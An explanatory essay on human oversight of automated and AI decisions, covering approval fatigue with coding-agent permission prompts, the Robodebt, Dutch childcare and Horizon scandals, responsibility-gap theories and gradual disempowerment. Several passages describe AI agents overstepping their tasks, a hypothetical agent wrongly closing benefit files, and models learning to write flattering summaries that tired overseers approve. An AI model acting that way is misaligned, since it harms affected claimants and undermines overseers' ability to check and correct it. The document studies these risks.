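*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often people follow bad advice and how often they fail to follow good advice. It compared 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail, decided whether it was friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed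 bad advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow good advice far more often, the cadets 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%.

The last two figures are almost certainly too high. They are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, but the advice was good in only about half of those, so the cadets failed to switch in 229 of roughly 258 rounds with good advice. They had got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of the time their answer was probably already correct and they didn't need to switch.

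If the cadets' first answers were still right 77% of the time, those who had answered wrongly kept their answer about half the time after good advice, and those who had answered correctly switched after bad advice about one time in ten. Ignoring good advice would still be the more common mistake, but by much less than the published figures imply. Kahn and colleagues also point out that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in themselves, not because they distrust the AI.

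The cadets' resistance to bad advice is the better-supported finding, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for skill at the task. They think military training may explain it. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, so other differences may have contributed.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents increase the number of actions people are asked to approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people check them. A research firm gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.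 The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

Automatic checking software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published these results to justify making the software check the default, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The test didn't measure how often the software blocks harmless commands. But a drop from 17% to 5% within a single session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

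In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use AI agents at work also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approving agents' actions one at a time "is already showing strain".

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), letting users write their own rules beforehand worked less well than having them review an agent's actions one at a time. The reviewers approved 40% of the requests in which the agent was overstepping its task, but among the first 94 participants, those who had written rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Asking users less often, about larger pieces of work, may work better. Claude Code's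 users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may simply have more reasons to dislike a plan.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than anyone can follow, so its user starts approving them anyway. The user then loses track of what the agent is doing and gets less practice at the underlying work, which makes later steps harder to judge. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, that model may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve.

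This position paper draws on other people's research and includes no tests of its own. The feedback loop is plausible but speculative, and the evidence that professionals lose skills by using AI is mixed, as in the studies of endoscopists. Anthropic's figures don't resolve this either, because a tester who has stopped paying attention after 50 prompts may be attentive again the next morning.

There is some evidence of a longer-lasting effect. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports that in his own research people came to rely more on assistance that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) therefore calls for agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use of a system, which a test on the day of installation would not show.

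### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who has little chance of catching an error can easily become a moral crumple zone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A blocked pipe led to a shutdown, and a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. No instrument in the control room showed the cooling water level directly, and the operators wrongly inferred from other readings that there was too much water. They switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear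 Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made mistakes, but managers had known about the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to spend hours alone watching a car that seldom needed her to intervene, a job that Bainbridge said nobody can do.

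The same can happen in a benefits office. Suppose an appeal tribunal asks the reviewer with 84 seconds per case why she approved a wrongful refusal. She can confirm that she signed it but can explain it only by repeating the software's reasons. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal has an actor to question and can have her disciplined, but it learns little about why the decision went wrong. The manager who set the target of 300 cases a day could tell it more. A human reviewer keeps a decision accountable only if the people who design the reviewer's job also have to answer for how they designed it.

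### What makes review work

Review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer knows something relevant that the system doesn't, or is better at the task, and has time to use that advantage. Allegheny's staff, for example, had details of each family's case in front of them when the score was wrong. There is less evidence on how to create these conditions than on what goes wrong without them. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual.

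Human review works better when the reviewer can check the system's evidence instead of judging its conclusion. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that recommends an answer for each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a test, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant than without it. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the gain in a real court may differ.

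Better presentation doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that asks its reviewers whether a new display helps them could therefore get a misleading answer.

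Reviewers can also decide for themselves before they see the system's output, which stops its answer from anchoring theirs. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think first, for instance by answering before the AI did. They also liked those designs least. Deciding first doesn't fully solve the problem. Everyone in the West Point study did so, and the public still followed bad advice in an estimated 18% of the rounds that contained it. Deciding first also uses up most of the time the system was meant to save. An agency could require it only for the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

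An agency can plant errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention, as Anthropic did in its test. Airports do this by showing baggage screeners fake images of weapons. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses planted errors a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would then stop trusting it. This objection is serious, since distrustful reviewers may overturn more correct decisions. An agency can reduce the risk by telling reviewers about each planted error right after they handle it, so that they don't count it against the real system. It must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

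Reviewers need enough time and the freedom to refuse without suffering for it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight". It recommends a minimum amount of review for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and protection for reviewers who disagree with the system. A formal right to override isn't enough, because American judges have always had one. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit when the output is approved. Under that rule, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog could not sign off the decisions.

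The override rate is a poor measure of whether human review works. A reviewer who approves 97% of decisions may be careless, or the system may be right 97% of the time. An agency needs to know what share of errors she catches and what share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. It can estimate the first by planting errors among the cases she reviews, but it needs many of them for a precise estimate. If she catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. To estimate the second, the agency can have a colleague decide a sample of the overturned cases without seeing the system's answer or hers.

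Mitchell and colleagues warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance and that people will change how they work to score well on whatever is measured. If the agency rewards overrides, for example, reviewers will overturn more decisions, including correct ones.

If the figures show that a reviewer adds more errors than she removes, the agency could give her different work instead of dismissing her. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, although this result was exploratory and doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. In an unemployment appeal, software might compare the wage records with the payslips while the referee asks the claimant why she left her job.

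Alternatively, the system could pass on only its low-confidence cases, which would give the reviewer far more than 84 seconds for each. But *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer, however competent she is. She would never see a mistake that the system made with high confidence, so she would also need to see a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

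## When an automated decision does harm, who answers for it?

Reviewers miss some errors and many systems have no reviewer, so wrong decisions reach people. Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Britain's Post Office Horizon affair are among the best-documented examples. None needed advanced AI. Australia's software did little more than divide a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. In all three cases, the authorities took years to admit the error.

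### Robodebt

Australia bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers' reports to the tax office may cover a whole year. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records to find people who had received too much. If the records differed and the person didn't explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights.

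Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of $26,000, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives benefits. Her employer reports $26,000 for the financial year, which starts in July. The software divides this by 26 and calculates that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she was unemployed. If the rules remove 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above $100 (the real ones were a little more complicated), she seems to have been overpaid by $450 in each of those 13 fortnights. This adds up to a debt of $5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

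Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for the first half of a financial year and then became a student. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that her 2019 court case led the government to admit the method was unlawful. It also cites an analysis of government data for the later royal commission, which found that at most 10% of people who earned anything while on the main payments had a stable income over the year. Among young people in that group, fewer than 3% did. Averaging was therefore almost certain to give the wrong income for some fortnights.

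The department had long compared its records with the tax office's, but only to decide which files to check. The royal commission's overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how officers used to examine about 20,000 files a year, contact the recipients and, if necessary, ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews and saved money by removing most of that work. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the Law Society Journal reports. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Recipients needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. In trials only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to average the incomes of most of those who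 didn't.

The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some went without food, and some took their own lives.

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual cases. The scheme carried on, and in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that it complied with the law. The government stopped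 raising debts from averages alone only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the method was unlawful, almost five years after the first warning.

Taxpayers have paid for the mistake. In 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million and add $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages about $3,800 each. Those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

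Individuals have suffered much less. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, both now retired. Mark Withnell had assured colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission didn't refer either of them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. Witnesses had to answer its questions, and in return the law prevents prosecutors from using their key admissions. In Bovens's terms, the forum got a fuller explanation by giving up some of its power to impose consequences.

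The commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget, and the departments had signed a checklist stating that it needed no legislation. Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 from her bank account to the scheme in 2017, called the lack of charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

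### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays much of the cost of childcare to parents in advance and settles the account afterwards. For years the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent had received €10,000 but couldn't show that she had paid her own share of €300, she had to return the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

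From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation for high scores. The scores only determined who was investigated. Officials demanded repayment and refused payment plans to parents they had labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

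The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of them from immigrant families. Some lost their homes or jobs. Authorities took more than a thousand of their children into care, although Statistics Netherlands could not show that the debts were the cause.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set her memo aside, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. The national ombudsman also criticised the office that year, in 2017. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

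In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the next month, but an election was already due in March, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after it. The finance ministry had reported its own tax authority to the prosecution service, which declined to open a criminal investigation. The prosecutors considered the authority immune as part of the state and saw no sign of crimes by individual officials. The privacy regulator fined the authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state. Parents recognised as victims receive at least €30,000 each.

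### Post Office Horizon

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's post offices from 1999. One fault came to light in 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland, where a branch manager moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts showed £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

That error was found and corrected, but many other managers had to repay money that had never existed. The Post Office told them their contracts made them liable for shortfalls. It could also prosecute them itself, without going through the police. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Courts convicted more than 900 people. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025,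 said that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the affair.

In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had not told courts about faults he knew of in the Horizon software. The Post Office didn't give this advice to the people convicted in its prosecutions. It fought their civil claim until 2019, about twenty years after Horizon was introduced, when the High Court ruled that the software had been unreliable. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

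The government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but said it would wait for the inquiry to finish. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost a royal honour. Police are investigating individuals and have said any trials are unlikely before 2028, when some of the wrongful convictions will be more than 25 years old.

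### Who had to prove what

All three authorities treated a figure or a suspicion as correct until the accused person disproved it. Under the older Australian procedure, an officer had to find evidence of a debt before demanding repayment. This was slow, but the department learned of a mistake when an employer's figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do the checking. When they gave up, the department recorded a debt instead of an error, so its results looked best when people were least able to respond.

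People often couldn't get the evidence they needed, either. An Australian might have needed records from a former employer that had gone out of business. A branch manager couldn't inspect Fujitsu's records, and a Dutch parent couldn't answer an accusation that had been redacted. They could all appeal, but in practice they had little ability to contest the decisions.

When people did ask who was responsible, each body could name another. In Australia, Human Services ran the scheme, but Social Services was responsible for the law and had accepted assurances from Human Services about averaging. Morrison relied on the departments, and his cabinet colleagues relied on summaries from the finance department. In Britain, the Post Office cited Fujitsu's assurances that Horizon was sound, Fujitsu had not brought the prosecutions, and ministers said the Post Office ran its own operations. Dutch officials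 could point to the court, which could point to the wording of the law.

Some of this reliance was reasonable, because a minister with 51 proposals can't redo the legal analysis of each one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that a minister is ultimately responsible for a misleading proposal, even if the minister did not personally fail. Thompson's problem of many hands therefore explains a lot, but it doesn't excuse the people who hid legal advice, because they knew what the next person in the chain was relying on.

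### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have worried about harder cases, in which nobody hid anything and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) traces such cases to machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Their behaviour depends on experience that their makers never saw and their operators can't interpret. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that it cannot fairly blame anyone for some of the harm they do.

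Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, which they call the culpability gap. A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own conduct to those it affects, as when a Dutch official couldn't tell a parent why the model had flagged her. A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public institution. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when designers and managers don't see preventing harm as their job. Robodebt is an example, since the royal commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for the 10% penalty.

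This division is useful because a remedy for one gap may not help with another. Explaining the Dutch model's scores would have helped parents defend themselves but would not have identified a guilty official, and convicting an official would not have told the parents what was in their files.

Others deny that there is much of a problem. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding someone responsible can be forward-looking, so people can respond to a harmful machine by correcting it. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, doesn't rule gaps out, but asks those who fear them to say when they occur and why they matter. Someone who releases a machine knowing that it may hurt people has taken a risk, and others can judge whether it was reasonable. If it was, the harm resembles an accident, and a compensation fund can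 pay for it without anyone being blamed.

Königs convincingly challenges the claim that using software that learns automatically clears people of blame for its mistakes. A hospital can't foresee each mistake its software will make, but it can decide whether to use untested software. His position is less comforting when the people who take the risk gain from it and others suffer. A department may think it reasonable to save a billion dollars by accepting some wrongful debts, but a recipient wouldn't. Someone outside the department therefore has to question its judgement, even if nobody is to blame for a particular error.

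Correcting a machine is also a weak substitute for holding a person responsible, because punishment doesn't work on software. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out that even if a developer gave a program an aversion to deletion, the developer could remove that aversion the next day. They compare deleting a faulty program to swatting a fly, which few people would call holding the fly responsible.

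### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn Matthias's argument into a mathematical theorem. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity that adds up to 1 and divide it among the people and AI systems involved. A legitimate division has to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
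- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem applies when people and AI systems form a feedback loop, for example when traders react to trading software that is also reacting to them. It measures each system's autonomy by multiplying the share of its actions that its supervisor wouldn't approve by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor can't infer. A system that scores 0.8 and 0.9 has an autonomy of 0.72.

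Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI system in the smallest such loop, and *n* the number of participants in that loop, human or artificial. The proof considers an outcome that only these participants can affect, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because each has to predict a system whose behaviour is partly hidden. Foreseeability then limits each share to 1 − *a*, and their total to *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon, and for a loop of three participants it is about 0.667.

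Their hypothetical examples, all with loops of three, show how quickly the total falls:

| System | Autonomy | Most that the three can bear together | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 0.175 | 2.475 | None |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 1.137 | None |
| The same trading system, more autonomous | 0.700 | 0.900 | 10% |
| More autonomous still | 0.867 | 0.399 | 60% |

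According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, an audit office cannot solve this unless it makes the systems more predictable, which would mean lowering *a*. The theorem doesn't apply if officials review a system's output and the system doesn't adapt to their response while they decide. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran 3,000 simulations, which they describe as a check of the model's internal consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

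The proof's limit on foresight has a serious weakness. Suppose the only possible outcomes are "harm" and "no harm", and the loop alone determines which occurs. A participant's probabilities for the two must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. But under that limit, neither can exceed 0.3 at an autonomy of 0.7. The mistake is to assume that someone who can't predict a machine's actions can't predict their result either. A trader may have no idea what a program will buy next and still be nearly certain that it will lose money this year.

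Even if that step were repaired, a critic would probably drop the foreseeability condition. A drunk driver may have only a small chance of killing someone on a given trip, but if he does, nobody would limit his responsibility to that fraction. Courts also sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, so that the victim can recover it from whichever one has money, and the shares then add up to more than 1.

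A critic who agrees with Königs might drop completeness instead and accept that some harm is nobody's fault. This only moves the threshold, which rises from 0.667 to 0.833 for a loop of three if half of the responsibility has to be assigned. Relaxing attributability makes more difference. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Courts already do something like this when they hold a company liable without deciding which employee was at fault.

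The theorem also allows AI systems to bear responsibility. In a loop of one official and two AI systems with an autonomy of 0.6, which is below the horizon, the official can bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility. The software has to bear at least 0.6, and no parliament can dismiss or fine it. An arrangement can therefore pass the test and still leave the public with nobody to hold to account for most of the harm. Adding participants also makes the test easier to pass. At an autonomy of 0.7, three participants can bear only 0.9 between them but four can bear 1.2, even if the fourth is a clerk who doesn't understand the decision. A manager could add such a clerk to pass the test, creating another moral crumple zone.

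### Ethics sinks and searchable records

Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI need not leave responsibility unassigned. They use the term "ethics sink" for a structure in which responsibility is lost, typically because people treat a machine as though it could be responsible and don't notice that nobody is. They argue that such structures result from people's design decisions, such as whether a system keeps records, whether its users can check its output and which official answers for it. An agency that buys a system without these features can be blamed for that choice.

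They compare an AI system to the rules and filing procedures of a bureaucracy, which shape what officials do without being responsible for anything. A civil servant may cite a procedure to justify a decision, but somebody else still answers for the procedure. They propose that agencies keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify a system's output, and use AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's legitimacy or long-term stability.

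Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can often check a large model's output without understanding how the model reached it. This is their reply to the usual objection that nobody fully understands that process. For example, if a system highlights where two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it is right. People's reasoning is also opaque, which is one reason bureaucracies rely on written files and appeals.

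Software may even be easier to examine than an official. If it stores its inputs and the program version it ran, an investigator can repeat a decision years later, whereas an official has to remember it and may have a reason to misremember. Schmitz and Bryson also warn that the belief that machines are unaccountable can be self-fulfilling, because an agency that thinks all AI is opaque won't insist on a system that keeps proper records.

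Schmitz and Bryson go too far in claiming that this kind of checking is "always feasible" in a bureaucracy. Officials can compare two documents, but they can't check a prediction that a family will neglect a child once the authorities have taken the child away. The same problem arises with predictions about defendants whom judges jail before trial. Checking is also expensive, and automation often saves money because agencies skip it. Schmitz and Bryson do acknowledge a drawback of replacing officials, who correct one another when their moral views differ and sometimes refuse bad instructions. An agency that replaces many of them with one system loses those objections, however good its records are.

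### How the theories fare against the three cases

Matthias's responsibility gap explains very little of what happened. Robodebt and Horizon didn't use machine learning. The Dutch model did, but officials and judges were the ones who made the repayment demands so harsh, and they understood the rule they were applying. Lawyers in all three countries had identified serious problems years before the authorities changed course. There were people to blame, but in most cases institutions failed to hold them accountable or took a very long time to do so.

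The accountability horizon doesn't explain any more about Robodebt. The software did exactly what the department had approved, so it had zero autonomy. Even if the theorem were sound, it would allow a complete and legitimate division of responsibility for the scheme. Yet courts and inquiries took more than a decade after the first legal warning to reach conclusions about the people involved. A government therefore can't show that anyone will answer for its AI systems just by keeping them below the horizon.

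The Australian case supports the claim that software is easier to examine than people. Anyone with a calculator and a set of payslips could show that an averaged debt was wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission needed 35 days of private hearings, about ten years after the events, to find out what officials had known. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services, could not recall whether a colleague had told her that new legislation was no longer necessary. The royal commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan no longer needed legislation, but the anti-corruption commission decided that several officials had honestly believed this, because the department had long used averaging as a last resort.

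The Dutch case also supports the claim. Investigators were able to establish that the model used nationality, which would have been much harder to prove about an official who kept quiet about their prejudice.

Software is easier to examine than a person only if nobody can secretly alter its records and the accused can get hold of them. Horizon kept detailed records, but Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, and for years the Post Office denied that this was possible. A manager on trial for theft could not rely on the log or easily obtain the data to challenge it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that departments make their algorithms available to independent experts.

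Schmitz and Bryson are right that people designed these failures. Leaving a telephone number off a letter is clearly a design decision. But they write as though the main danger were carelessness or confusion about what machines are. Robodebt's designers left out human contact because the projected savings depended on doing so, and Withnell misled the colleagues who might have stopped him. Australia already had clear lines of accountability on paper, from officials to secretaries to ministers to parliament. An agency that profits from an error, like a landlord whose pricing software charges too much, will probably fix it only if outsiders can force it to.

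Future systems may produce more of the cases Matthias had in mind. Suppose a benefits agency tests an AI agent carefully, but the agent then clears its backlog in a way no one foresaw, by closing the files of people who write long letters. It may be that no official deserves punishment for the first closed file, but the agency still owes those people their money and an explanation. If the agency learns of the problem in March and the agent is still closing files in June, Matthias's argument no longer excuses anyone who knew and could have stopped it.

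## Could many sensible delegations add up to a permanent loss of control?

An agency that finds its AI agent wrongly closing files can switch it off and put people back on the work, but only if it still has people who can do it and someone outside the agency has the power to insist. Some researchers worry that thousands of separate delegations, each sensible, could erode both conditions until people no longer control the institutions that govern them. They call this gradual disempowerment. Unlike most stories of AI catastrophe, it doesn't require any system to rebel or deceive anyone.

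### The argument, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case for the economy, culture and the state. Condensed, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI could do nearly all of that work, which would remove the need.
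3. Companies and states that kept people in charge anyway would lose out to rivals that didn't.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, and perhaps eventually the means to stay alive.

A farmer, a shipping company and a barista help supply a woman's cup of coffee because she can pay for it, whether or not they care about her. She can usually pay because someone needs her work. Kulveit and his co-authors note that about 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. AI may be different because it could do the new tasks too.

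Competition then makes it hard to hold back. If a company's managers review every investment, a rival whose software invests by itself can act sooner, and shareholders will notice. A state that keeps human officers in command may fear a neighbour that gives command to AI. People could lose influence this way even if none of these decision-makers wants them to.

The fourth premise is that people cannot rely on a healthy institution to rescue a failing one. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI companies. People still have an income, but they depend for it on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue. The AI companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

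People might take a long time to notice the loss of control, because its early stages could look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, where elections continue but have little effect on what the government does.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the gradual disempowerment argument depends on institutions being responsive enough today for people to correct them. If institutions are less responsive than that, remedies that rely on voters or consumers will be weaker too.

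### The comparison with oil states

The main historical evidence for the first premise comes from "rentier states", whose governments rely on outside income such as oil sales rather than taxes. A government that needs taxes has to keep its people productive and reasonably willing to pay, so they can demand something in return. With enough oil income, it can ignore most of them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

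Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses about 8% of its revenue and has a strong reason to negotiate. If those taxes provide only 5%, it loses 0.5% and has little reason to negotiate. Income from AI companies could make a government less dependent on its workers, as income from oil can. The United Arab Emirates, which plans to use AI agents across half of its government, already charges no personal income tax.

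Oil doesn't determine a country's politics, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about whether oil generally hinders democracy. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that it does, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that it does not.

The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to replace many of these people too.

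### Keeping the title and losing the power

A government might begin to lose control by handing its paperwork to AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to separate formal authority (the right to decide) from governing power (the capacity to process the information a decision depends on). No emperor could read every report from so large a territory, so power tended to move to the people who controlled what reached him.

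Officials and eunuchs in imperial China gained influence over the emperors they served. In the third century BC the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that nobody dared to contradict him. Emperors of the Tang dynasty used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Under the Ming dynasty, senior secretaries attached a draft reply to each report, and a busy emperor could simply approve it.

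Niu argues that AI systems now choose and rank the documents, summarise them and draft the decision all at once, and that their training may reward them for agreeing with the user. A referee who signs an AI-drafted ruling on unemployment benefit has the formal authority and can reject a bad draft, but she can't notice that a document is missing if she never knew it existed.

The comparison with Zhao Gao is loose, since he wanted power and software need not want anything. Officials may also gladly accept delegating to AI because it saves them hours. Chinese history suggests that this delegation would be hard to undo. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 and tried to govern without one, but the paperwork remained, and later emperors came to depend on secretaries instead.

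Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that such governments may absorb mistakes internally before the public sees them. Australia's government did keep Robodebt going for years while tribunals rejected individual debts. But capable governments may simply make fewer mistakes, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

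*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how officials could lose the ability to object at all. In its scenario, governments use artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work, to allocate resources. These systems draw attention to visible crises at the expense of slow problems ("salience capture"). Each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention, until the institution can no longer do long-term work ("capacity cascade"). The systems also keep pursuing the goals people first gave them, even after the public's values have changed ("value lock-in").

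Suppose a flood agency has six engineers who plan river defences. Every winter it moves some of them to emergency work, and after a few years the best have left. The agency then has an AI system plan the defences. Residents still have a legal right to challenge the plan, but nobody left on the staff can tell whether it is wrong or understand a challenge to it. Hiring a new team would take money that the agency needs for the next flood.

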